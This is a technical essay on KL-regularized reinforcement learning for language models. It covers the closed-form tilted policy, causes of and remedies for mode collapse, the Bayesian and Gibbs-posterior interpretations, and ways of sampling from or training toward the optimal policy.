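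The other is the property already noted for 0/1 rewards, that responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. Lowering β makes all correct solutions more likely at the expense of wrong answers, but it doesn't change how likely a rare correct solution is relative to a common one.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response is more likely. Responses a and b are equally likely when r(b) − r(a) = β (log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b)). In the running example, C overtakes B at β = 1/log 3, or 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated problem with two groups of good responses. One group had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was much less likely under the reference. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.13, and the preferred group changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

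*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same closed form. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of mode collapse is therefore more useful for anyone who plans to sample from the model.

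Still, the exponential amplification of small reward gaps is the more serious of their two mechanisms, because it destroys variety that the reference had. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy is exactly as varied among correct responses as the reference was, so "collapse" is misleading unless the reference was already lopsided.

The closed form does not fully explain one of the paper's own experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all runs but one eventually produced only a single number. Most settled on 1, the more likely number under the reference, but some settled on 2. The optimal policy never favors the response that is less likely under the reference when both have equal reward, so the runs that settled on 2 did not reach it.

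### Would the opposite divergence help?

When a simple distribution is fitted to one with several peaks, minimizing the divergence used here, often called "reverse KL", tends to put the fit on a single peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over all of them. Many papers blame reverse KL for collapse, usually because of this contrast. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the contrast depends on the fit being too simple, such as a single bell curve. A sufficiently flexible model can match the target exactly, and then both divergences are zero.

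Moreover, replacing the penalty with β KL(π_ref‖π) changes the target itself. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, where Λ is a constant, and therefore

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

The constant Λ is larger than the top reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula assumes the reference can produce a response with the top reward. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their ratio under the reference, and as β goes to zero the policy approaches the same limit as before. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training on this objective is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target, so the intuition about covering all the peaks does not apply here.

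Switching to a forward-KL penalty does not solve the problem, but it does soften the effect of unequal rewards. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01. The usual penalty makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Solving for Λ shows that the forward-KL penalty makes it about 20 times as likely. The same β need not mean the same strength in the two objectives, but as β shrinks, a ratio that grows like 1/β grows much more slowly than one that grows like exp(1/β).

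### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and alter the reward instead, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor, z, the good response in the batch that the reference finds most probable. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

in place of its own. The second term exactly makes up for y's lower reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely in the new target. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

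With MARA, many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. MARA helped less on harder tasks. On open-ended questions, answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell into 4.14 distinct classes on average, compared with 3.88 for a similar algorithm without MARA and 4.01 before training. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences may be noise. MARA with a forward-KL penalty did better, at 4.62. In two drug-design tasks, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 5,433 to 5,635.

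Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want the policy to reproduce the distribution of human preferences. If 51 percent of people prefer coffee to tea, a model choosing between them should suggest coffee 51 percent of the time. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, each response should then have probability proportional to exp(r). At β = 1 the tilted policy multiplies that probability by π_ref, so any bias in the reference distorts the result. Xiao and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus with a weight of one makes the policy match human preferences, and that every other regularizer that does so differs from it only by terms that don't affect the optimum. They also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

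Xiao and colleagues' remedy discards the reference, which also removes the pressure toward fluent text. When they applied it directly to a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the output had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7 under the usual penalty. (Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, and natural writing scores low.) They then restricted the method to responses that resemble natural language. This version reduced the KL divergence between the model and the target preferences by 41 percent for the small model and 29 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. MARA runs a similar risk because it also cancels the reference's influence among the responses it classifies as good, so it depends on a scorer that rejects badly written text.

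A third proposal rewards rare outcomes more. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, sample a group of responses and divide each reward by how often its final outcome appears in the group. Without a KL penalty, training then settles on a policy where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested this on puzzles with a known set of valid answers. Compared with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, the method raised the share of valid answers found from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5 to 61 percent for Boolean programs.

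These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they come from tasks where outcomes are easy to count. Using the method for essays would require a rule for when two differently worded essays count as the same outcome. The results also varied with group size. With four samples per group, the method found 18 percent of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO.

The drug-design results are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues used the same two tasks and the same baseline program, REINVENT, as GX-Chen and colleagues. On one task, GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found 100 good molecules after about 1,430 evaluations, but in the runs by Sinha and colleagues it had found about one after 5,000. The set-ups must differ in some way, so the 1,478 molecules that Sinha and colleagues' own method found are hard to compare with other results.

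The remedies imply quite different policies for the running example. Here β is 0.5 where it applies, and MARA counts B and C as good:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 |
| Forward-KL penalty | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.715 |
| MARA | 0.119 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Preference matching | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

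MARA ignores that C scores twice as high as B, which makes sense only if differences above the threshold don't matter. Inverse probability scaling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward would change its probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 but leave the tilted policy unchanged.

These choices reflect a disagreement about whether to preserve the reference's proportions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) treats the filtered model as the ideal target because it keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers. Xiao and colleagues regard those proportions as a bias to remove. Both positions are reasonable for the cases their proponents have in mind. The reference's tendency to write readable proofs is worth keeping, but how often it recommends coffee reflects its training text, and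 there is no reason to expect that frequency to match what people want.

### When training misses the target

Researchers often measure diversity on checkable problems by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues report in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) that reinforcement learning can push pass@k below the original model's, even as single attempts succeed more often. The models they trained with the usual KL penalty, or with none, could answer only about 85 percent of the problems they had previously solved.

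The closed form cannot explain this decline in the models trained with a penalty. With a pass/fail reward, the tilted policy gives every correct response a higher probability than the reference does, at any β, so its pass@k is higher for every k. This argument covers only the training prompts, because results on new prompts also depend on how the network generalizes. If pass@k falls below the reference's on the training prompts, the trained policy is not the optimal one, and the cause must involve training or the limits of the network.

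Dymetman considers the case where the target is not realizable, meaning the model cannot represent it exactly, so training selects among imperfect policies. As β shrinks, a small advantage in pass rate outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference. A language model can easily memorize one correct answer but may be unable to spread its probability over all of them in the right proportions. The best policy it can represent may then be close to one that always repeats a single answer.

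Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 pass, and the reference model produces one of them 35 percent of the time. The trained policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot copy the first token directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on a single sequence. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six passing sequences that don't repeat one token throughout, which the trained policy rarely produces at either β.

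In a second run, Dymetman removed the restriction so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly. Training by exact gradient ascent still collapsed when β was small, so the limits of the network are not the whole explanation. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. The target was the same in both cases, so the path that training took must have made the difference.

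Sinha and colleagues propose an explanation for that path. In ordinary reward maximization, a response's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common one gets a larger update and its lead grows. In one of their experiments, 35 routes across a grid led to one goal and 7 led to another with the same reward. If every route were equally likely, the policy would reach the first goal five times as often as the second, but after training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, it reached the first goal almost every time.

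They claim that this drift makes collapse inevitable and that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization. That is too strong when there is a penalty. Training then maximizes the modified reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), which is the same for every response at the tilted policy, so all advantages are zero there and the drift stops. But when β is tiny, the penalty corrects the policy only weakly, so the policy may drift close to a single answer long before the correction has any visible effect. This would explain the integer experiment, including the runs that settled on the less likely number, better than GX-Chen and colleagues' account of the target does.

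The direction of the divergence may still matter if the problem lies in training. On prompts that the original model already answers almost perfectly, Li and colleagues apply no reward, only a forward-KL term computed from the original model's own answers. On harder prompts, they maximize reward with no penalty. They report better single-attempt accuracy and pass@k than GRPO on mathematics and database queries. This doesn't contradict the result of GX-Chen and colleagues, who analyze an objective in which reward and penalty act on the same prompt. On a prompt without a reward, the original model is optimal under either direction of KL. The practical advantage of the forward direction is that it uses samples from the original model, so training still includes answers that the new policy has stopped giving. However, the method also changes which prompts carry a penalty, so comparing it with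 standard training doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

Kruszewski and colleagues use forward KL to measure the policy's distance from the filtered model instead of from the reference. The usual direction doesn't work here because KL(π‖filtered model) is infinite for any policy that ever fails. They train with a family of divergences set by a parameter α, where 0 gives forward KL and 1 gives reverse KL. On theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, low values of α gave the best chance of finding a proof in 256 attempts among the methods they compared, while high values gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. This tradeoff can be steep. In the small example that Dymetman studied, the restricted policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL covers the correct sequences far better than the collapsed policy, but it passes only 39 percent of the time,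 hardly more than the untrained reference.

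## In what sense is this Bayesian inference?

The formula for the tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule starts from a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the data under that hypothesis) and divides by the evidence (the overall probability of the data). The result is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues match the terms one by one:

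| Bayes' rule | Reward maximization with a KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Prior | Reference policy, π_ref |
| Likelihood | exp(r/β) |
| Evidence | Partition function, Z(x) |
| Posterior | Tilted policy, π* |

The table has no entry for the data. Bayes' rule describes how to learn from an observation, and it isn't obvious what the observation is when a reward model scores a response.

### Approval as the observation

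Control theorists get around this by inventing an observation, an approach known as control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a binary variable to each step of a decision problem. The variable is 1 if the step is "optimal", and the probability of a 1 is the exponential of the step's reward. Finding good actions then means inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal.

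For a language model, we can treat the whole response as one step. Let O be the event that the response is optimal, and set

p(O|y) = exp(r(y)/β).

Bayes' rule with π_ref as the prior gives

p(y|O) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / p(O), where p(O) = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The denominator is Z, so the posterior is the tilted policy. The name "optimal" is slightly misleading, because a mediocre response also has some chance of counting as optimal. O is easier to understand as the approval of a judge who approves each response y with probability p(O|y). The tilted policy is the distribution of the reference policy's responses that the judge approves.

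A probability can't exceed 1, so this reading requires every reward to be zero or less. Levine notes that if the reward has an upper limit, we can subtract the maximum from every reward without changing the policy. In the three-response example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the judge approves A 13.5 percent of the time, B 36.8 percent of the time and C always. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100, which sum to 0.292, the overall chance of approval. Dividing by that sum gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, the same tilted policy as before.

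In control problems, the maximum can be hard to find. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) subtracts it explicitly, but notes that its value is generally unknown when the event covers all future steps. Levine instead drops the event and treats exp(r/β) as a weight, which can be any positive number. This gives the same policy but leaves no observation to condition on.

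With a pass/fail reward, the judge always approves a correct answer and approves a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). This probability is 13.5 percent at β = 0.5 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β means a stricter judge.

Conditioning on success can go wrong when chance affects the outcome. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy chooses equally often between a safe action with reward 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The gamble's mean reward is 0.1, but its average weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221. The safe action's weight is e⁵, or about 148, so the posterior gives the gamble a probability of 60 percent. Levine explains that exact inference treats the agent as if it could influence its luck. His correction keeps the outcome probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change, which lowers the gamble's probability to less than 1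 percent. Plain text generation avoids the problem because adding a token to a response has a deterministic result. The correction would matter for a model that runs web searches or talks with a user, because the model doesn't control the search results or the user's replies.

### The objective as a lower bound on the evidence

Computing a posterior exactly is often impossible. Variational inference instead picks the closest distribution from a family that is easier to handle, usually by maximizing a quantity called the evidence lower bound. For any policy π that gives every response a positive probability,

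log p(O) = log Σ_y π_ref(y) p(O|y)

= log Σ_y π(y) [π_ref(y) p(O|y) / π(y)]

≥ Σ_y π(y) log [π_ref(y) p(O|y) / π(y)]

= E[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref).

The second line multiplies and divides by π(y). The third uses Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs). The last line substitutes exp(r/β) for p(O|y), which gives J(π)/β. Maximizing the penalized objective is therefore the same as maximizing the evidence lower bound.

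The gap between the bound and log p(O) is KL(π‖π*), by the identity derived earlier. This gap is 0.0080 nats for the policy that gives each of the three responses probability 1/3.

Korbak and colleagues, who give this derivation for β = 1, argue that it explains where the KL penalty comes from. We have to add the penalty to reward maximization to prevent collapse, but if we start from the posterior, the bound already contains it.

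### What the Bayesian reading makes easier

The Bayesian interpretation shows how to combine rewards. If one scorer rates accuracy and another rates style, adding their rewards multiplies the two likelihoods, since exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) = exp(r₁/β) exp(r₂/β). Bayes' rule also multiplies the likelihoods of independent observations. We can also apply the rewards in stages. Suppose we split the example's rewards into a first reward of 0, 1 and 1 and a second of 0, 0 and 1. At β = 1, the first reward changes the reference probabilities to 0.356, 0.483 and 0.161. Taking that policy as the new reference and applying the second reward gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, the same result as applying the full reward once.

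This works only if the second stage uses the first stage's policy as its reference. If it uses the original reference instead, its optimum does not depend on the first reward. The rewards should also carry separate information. Two reward models trained on the same human judgments provide largely the same information, and counting one reward twice has the same effect as halving β. In the example, that would raise the probability of C from 0.343 to 0.660 without any new evidence that C is better.

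*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the idea to a model's whole development. Pretraining with feedback, supervised fine-tuning, prompting and RLHF each add evidence about what people want, and the posterior from one stage serves as the prior for the next. Korbak distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that the policies RLHF produces in practice are best understood as conditioned models. The closed form supports only the weaker claim, because it describes the optimal policy and does not determine which policy a training run reaches.

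Korbak and colleagues see a more fundamental advantage in separating modelling (choosing the target distribution) from inference (approximating it). The target need not come from exponentiating a reward. To stop a dialogue system from swearing, for example, we can use the filtered model from the previous section as the target, counting every response with a curse word as a failure.

When a trained model behaves badly, we can then ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it. The work on diversity discussed earlier has examples of both. Runs in the integer experiment that settled on the less likely number were failures of inference. The target itself is wrong when β is so small that a poem with a slightly lower score gets almost no probability.

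*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a general bound for faults of the second kind. It groups responses by strategy, such as different approaches to a mathematics problem. If the best strategy has reference probability ν and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, its probability in the target is at least

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) exp(−Δ/β)).

If the reference policy uses a strategy one time in a hundred, and that strategy earns 0.1 more reward than the alternatives, then at β = 0.01 the optimal policy uses it more than 99.5 percent of the time. Better training would therefore only bring the model closer to using one strategy.

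Korbak and colleagues say that the choice of target is independent of the method of approximation. This is true by definition but less so in practice, because β determines both the target and how difficult it is to reach. In Dymetman's small experiments, for example, training collapsed at low β even when the target was realizable.

The separation also lets us treat training and decoding as two ways to target the same posterior. KL-regularized training fits a model to it. Decoding-time methods sample from it by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing how the model generates text, for example by discarding unacceptable responses and drawing again.

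Tomihari and Sato approximated the same target distribution in both ways, using the reference model's own log probability as the reward and β = 1/3. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 50.8 percent correctly with ordinary sampling. Approximate sampling from the target raised this to 71.4 percent. A copy of the model trained on samples from the target reached 64.3 percent with ordinary sampling, using much less computation per answer. Since the target was the same, the difference between 71.4 and 64.3 percent reflects how well each method approximated it.

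### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They call their argument a double dissociation. Reward maximization without divergence minimization makes the model degenerate, while divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. They infer that divergence minimization accounts for the success of KL-regularized reward maximization.

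Their main example of the second kind is generative distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in 2021. The designer first specifies an explicit target distribution. It may impose a rule on every response, such as the ban on curse words, or fix an average, such as a requirement that half of all generated biographies describe women. Training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π*‖π), from this target to the model. This divergence is an average over responses from the target, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes an average over the model's own responses, so the two are no longer equivalent. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC performs comparably to KL-regularized training.

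The first half of the argument looks weaker now than it did in 2022. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance with β = 0. These results show that maximizing reward with no explicit penalty can succeed by measures many researchers care about. They don't refute the mathematics of collapse, since accuracy can rise while variety falls, and a training run that starts from the reference may stop long before it reaches the optimum.

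The second half shows that training can succeed without maximizing an expected reward, but not that the reward contributes little. GDC's target also depends on a score or a rule. Without one, the target would be the reference itself, and the model would learn nothing.

GDC's targets also fit the reward formulation. A target that fixes an average is an exponential tilt of the reference, and the target without curse words is the limit of the optimal policy under a pass/fail reward as β goes to zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a reward from a desired target. The reward is positive for outputs that are less likely under the reference than under the target and negative for those that are more likely, and its KL-regularized optimum is exactly the target. This works for any target that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference.

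The two descriptions of the penalized objective are equivalent. J(π) and −β KL(π‖π*) differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient, and no experiment with this objective could show which description explains its success. Sinha and colleagues describe the objective in the opposite way, saying that expected reward pushes the policy toward collapse and the penalty counteracts it, but their description predicts the same optimum.

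GDC differs from the usual method in the direction of the divergence, which matters when the target isn't realizable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses how reverse KL can preserve old skills better than forward KL, even though forward KL favors covering the whole target. Under forward KL, a model of limited flexibility may have to take probability away from old behavior to cover a new target, while reverse KL lets it shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest alone.

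The argument therefore supports a milder conclusion than Korbak and colleagues draw. The Bayesian description is more general and gives a reason for the penalty, but this doesn't make reinforcement learning the wrong framework. Levine treats the same kind of objective as a form of reinforcement learning. Korbak's thesis describes RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution, but also uses a technique from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise in GDC's gradient estimates.

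### A posterior without a likelihood

A more basic objection is that the judge is usually fictional. In RLHF, the difference between two rewards estimates the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so exp(r/β) is not the probability of any choice a person made. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the control-as-inference framework as probabilistic inference in the sense of "computation, not statistical inference".

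Korbak and colleagues give one case in which the Bayesian reading is literal, where the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted policy is the reference policy conditioned on its text being inoffensive, and Z is the share of the reference policy's output that is inoffensive. At β = 0.1, the likelihood becomes that probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges all had to approve the text. A text with a 90 percent chance of being inoffensive then has a likelihood of only 0.35. The original problem doesn't involve ten judges, so even in this case the reading is literal only at β = 1.

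*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues for generalized Bayes, in which a loss function can take the place of the likelihood. The updated distribution, called a Gibbs posterior, is proportional to the prior times exp(−η × loss), where η sets how strongly the loss counts. Ordinary Bayes is the special case in which η is 1 and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The tilted policy is the Gibbs posterior with −r as the loss and 1/β as η. The justification for this rule is coherence. According to *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020), the rule follows from a restrictive definition of a coherent belief update. One part of coherence is that updating on two losses in turn gives the same result as updating on their sum, as in the two-stage example.

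McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, accept the formula but dispute that the result is generally a belief. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The test is whether exp(−η × loss), summed over all possible data, gives the same total for every hypothesis. The imaginary judge passes this test once we assign the remaining probability to disapproval, but only because we defined the judge that way.

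When the check fails, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior, a rule for choosing at random among actions. This seems the right description of a tilted policy, because a language model's policy is a rule for choosing responses, and there is usually no single "true" response to have beliefs about. The reference policy is then a default way of behaving and need not express anyone's beliefs.

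Under this interpretation, Z differs from the evidence in ordinary Bayesian statistics, which measures how well a model predicted the data and can be used to compare models. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the policy, so a higher Z does not indicate a better reward model. Always subtracting the maximum reward removes this ambiguity, but Z then measures how much of the reference policy's probability lies on responses that score near the maximum, which is a poor measure of how good the top-scoring response is.

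It also explains why β has to be chosen. Unlike a real likelihood, a loss has no fixed scale, so McAlinn and Takanashi treat the scale as part of the user's preferences. Statisticians can calibrate it, for example by matching the posterior's spread to the variation they would expect between samples of data, but a policy has no obvious counterpart to that variation. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on hyperparameters, and the more practical advice, such as Dymetman's suggestion to start from a target pass rate, comes from looking at the resulting behavior. Korbak and colleagues also don't explain the finding that mean reward rises roughly with the square root of KL divergence during training. The square-root rule for tilted policies near the reference partly explains this.

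If the tilted policy is treated as a decision rule, its randomness needs a justification. McAlinn and Takanashi show that under the standard axioms of expected utility, randomizing never beats picking a best action, which is the decision-theoretic version of distribution collapse. A preference for a spread-out policy must therefore come from something like the KL penalty.

McAlinn and Takanashi argue for KL in particular by considering tasks that split into unrelated parts. If the rewards for two parts add, and the reference handles the parts independently, the optimal policy should do so too. The usual KL penalty gives such a policy because the exponential of a sum is a product. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that no other f-divergence does (f-divergences are a family that includes both directions of KL). One step of their proof uses only the fact that the divergence adds over independent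 parts, which is also true of forward KL, so this step alone doesn't rule out forward KL. Their conclusion still holds, because the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty doesn't handle the parts independently. They add that the argument doesn't apply when the parts of a task interact, as the paragraphs of an essay do.

Gibbs posteriors also come with guarantees about how well a result will generalize to new data. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that these guarantees concern the estimation of a model's parameters, and doesn't claim them for its own posterior over inputs. We likewise can't assume that they hold for a distribution over responses.

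### One template for prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses the Gibbs posterior to connect three ways of adapting a language model: in-context learning (ICL), supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and KL-regularized reinforcement learning. In ICL, the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers. Fan describes all three methods as first constructing a posterior from a reference model and a signal, then fitting a model to it by minimizing forward KL.

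In-context learning uses the likelihood of the examples as its signal, and the ideal prediction averages over the tasks that could have produced them. The signal in reinforcement learning is the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from the reference policy, each weighted by exp(r/β), minimizes forward KL to the tilted policy, so this weighted form of imitation can have the same target as reinforcement learning.

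The template groups together two kinds of posterior. In-context learning can produce a belief about the task because the examples in a prompt are real observations, while a reward usually produces only a decision rule. Fan also describes standard reinforcement learning algorithms as approximating the forward-KL fit, although the penalized objective minimizes reverse KL. The two fits are the same if the policy class contains the target, but can otherwise differ considerably. Fan claims equivalence only for the targets and the general form of the updates.

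The experiments support the template only weakly. With sampling anchored to the reference, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO changed a 4-billion-parameter model in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1.000. Without the anchor, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. But PPO and GRPO are similar algorithms, so their agreement doesn't test the link to supervised fine-tuning. The similarity between GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning was only 0.1 to 0.2, even with the anchor.

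Another experiment is meant to show that training fails when the sampled responses rarely overlap with the posterior. With long reasoning on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, every answer received the same reward in 99 percent of the groups of sampled answers, which left almost no training signal. With reasoning off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, that figure fell to 60 percent. But the share of answers the grader could read also rose from 0.6 to 85 percent, so the first setting may have failed mainly because the answers were cut off.

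In a comparison with equal budgets, a reward-weighted method solved 106 of 256 mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning solved 100, GRPO solved 97, and the untrained model solved 83. The differences among the three training methods were within the statistical noise. This is consistent with a shared target, but also with three unrelated methods that happen to work about equally well.

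## How is the optimum reached when its normalizing constant cannot be computed?

The normalizing constant Z(x) in the formula for the tilted policy is a sum over every possible response, and it has too many terms for any computer to add up. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, and each would need its own reward.

Z(x) is also an average, E_ref[exp(r/β)], so we could try to estimate it from samples of the reference policy, but the exponential lets rare responses dominate the average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, β is 0.1, and the reference passes one time in 10,000. A pass then contributes exp(10), or about 22,000, and Z is about 3.2. But about 90 percent of batches of 1,000 responses contain no pass, and those batches give an estimate of exactly 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves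 that such estimates of β log Z are never too high on average. With a single sampled response, the estimate equals that response's reward.

The normalizing constant Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so we don't need it to compare two of those responses. Most practical methods need only such comparisons.

### From whole responses to single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so we need the tilted policy's probability for the next token. Let s be a partial response, including the prompt, and let π(s) be the probability that a response begins with s. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with s gives

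π*(s) = π_ref(s) E_ref[exp(r/β) | s] / Z,

where the average runs over the ways the reference policy might finish s. The soft value of s is

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s],

so π*(s) = π_ref(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z. Writing the same expression for s with a token a added, and dividing one by the other, removes Z:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β).

Each token's probability therefore changes according to how much the token raises the soft value. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that also allows rewards at intermediate steps. Todorov's rule for transitions between states has the same form, with the negative of the lowest expected cost in place of the soft value.

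Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives back the tilted policy. The soft value of the complete response is its reward, and the soft value of the bare prompt is β log Z. The soft values in between cancel, because each appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The product is therefore π_ref(y|x) exp((r − β log Z)/β), which equals π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/Z.

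A soft value lies between the reference's average reward from s and the highest reward it can reach from s. It approaches the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. Suppose β = 1 and the reference picks each of two first tokens half the time. After one of them, it earns 0 or 4 with equal chance. After the other, it always earns 2. The mean reward is 2 either way, but the soft values are log((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 3.33, and 2. The optimal policy therefore picks the riskier token 79 percent of the time.

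The risky token is preferable because the same policy also chooses the later tokens, not because risk itself is valuable. After that token, the policy reaches the reward of 4 about 98 percent of the time. If a coin toss outside the model's control decided between 0 and 4, there would be no reason to prefer the risky token. Levine's correction for chance outcomes computes the soft value with a plain average over the coin toss and an exponential average only over the model's tokens.

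The token rule only moves the difficulty to computing V(s), which contains a sum over every continuation of s. But this soft value is a single number for each partial response, and a network can learn to predict it.

### Why ordinary advantages lead elsewhere

Reinforcement learning usually scores a token by its advantage, the mean reward after the token minus the mean reward before it. Putting advantages into the exponent in place of differences in soft value does not generally give the optimal policy. In the example, both first tokens have an advantage of zero, so this rule leaves them at 50 percent each. It treats the later tokens correctly, but its objective is 2.66 against a maximum of 2.87. The shortfall, 0.205, is the divergence of the 50–50 choice from the optimal 79–21 one.

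Zhang traces the discrepancy to the normalizing constants. The advantages along a response add up to the reward minus a constant, as differences in soft value do. But we have to renormalize the exponentiated advantages at every token, and the product of these normalizing constants depends on the response. In the example, this product is 3.76 after the risky token and 1 after the safe one, which is the ratio of 79 to 21 that the rule misses. The two rules agree only if this product is the same for every response to the prompt.

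Advantages can still reliably improve a policy step by step, as long as training recomputes them as the policy changes and includes future KL penalties. But a single exponential step using the reference policy's own advantages does not generally produce π*.

### Sampling from the tilted policy without training

Rejection sampling samples exactly from the optimal policy and needs only the highest possible reward, r_max. We draw a response from the reference, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise try again. The imaginary judge in the Bayesian reading accepts responses with this same probability. The expected number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is also the largest factor by which the tilted policy raises any response's probability. It is 3.4 in the three-response example at β = 1, and about 6,900 when the reference passes one time in 10,000 and β is 0.1.

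It may be impossible to do much better than rejection sampling in general. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) reports a lower bound by Foster and colleagues on the number of samples needed to reach a near-optimal policy. The bound is proportional to the smaller of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the upper limit on the reward, and the same largest factor that determines how many samples rejection sampling needs. This is a worst-case result, and real tasks may have structure that a method can use, but it suggests that finding responses the reference almost never produces may take many samples.

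In importance resampling, we draw a fixed number n of responses and pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so a sum over n terms replaces Z. The result is only approximate, because the method can't return a response it didn't draw. In the rare-pass example, the tilted policy passes 69 percent of the time, but resampling from 1,000 draws passes less than 10 percent. As β goes to zero, the method becomes best-of-n sampling.

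Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, respond to this by shifting the distribution they sample from. They add random noise to the output of the network's second-to-last layer, weight each noise pattern by the reward of the response it produced, move the center of the noise toward the better patterns, and repeat. Rewards rose faster than with best-of-n for the same number of samples. However, their KL penalty applies to the noise rather than the text, so the optimum they approximate is not π*.

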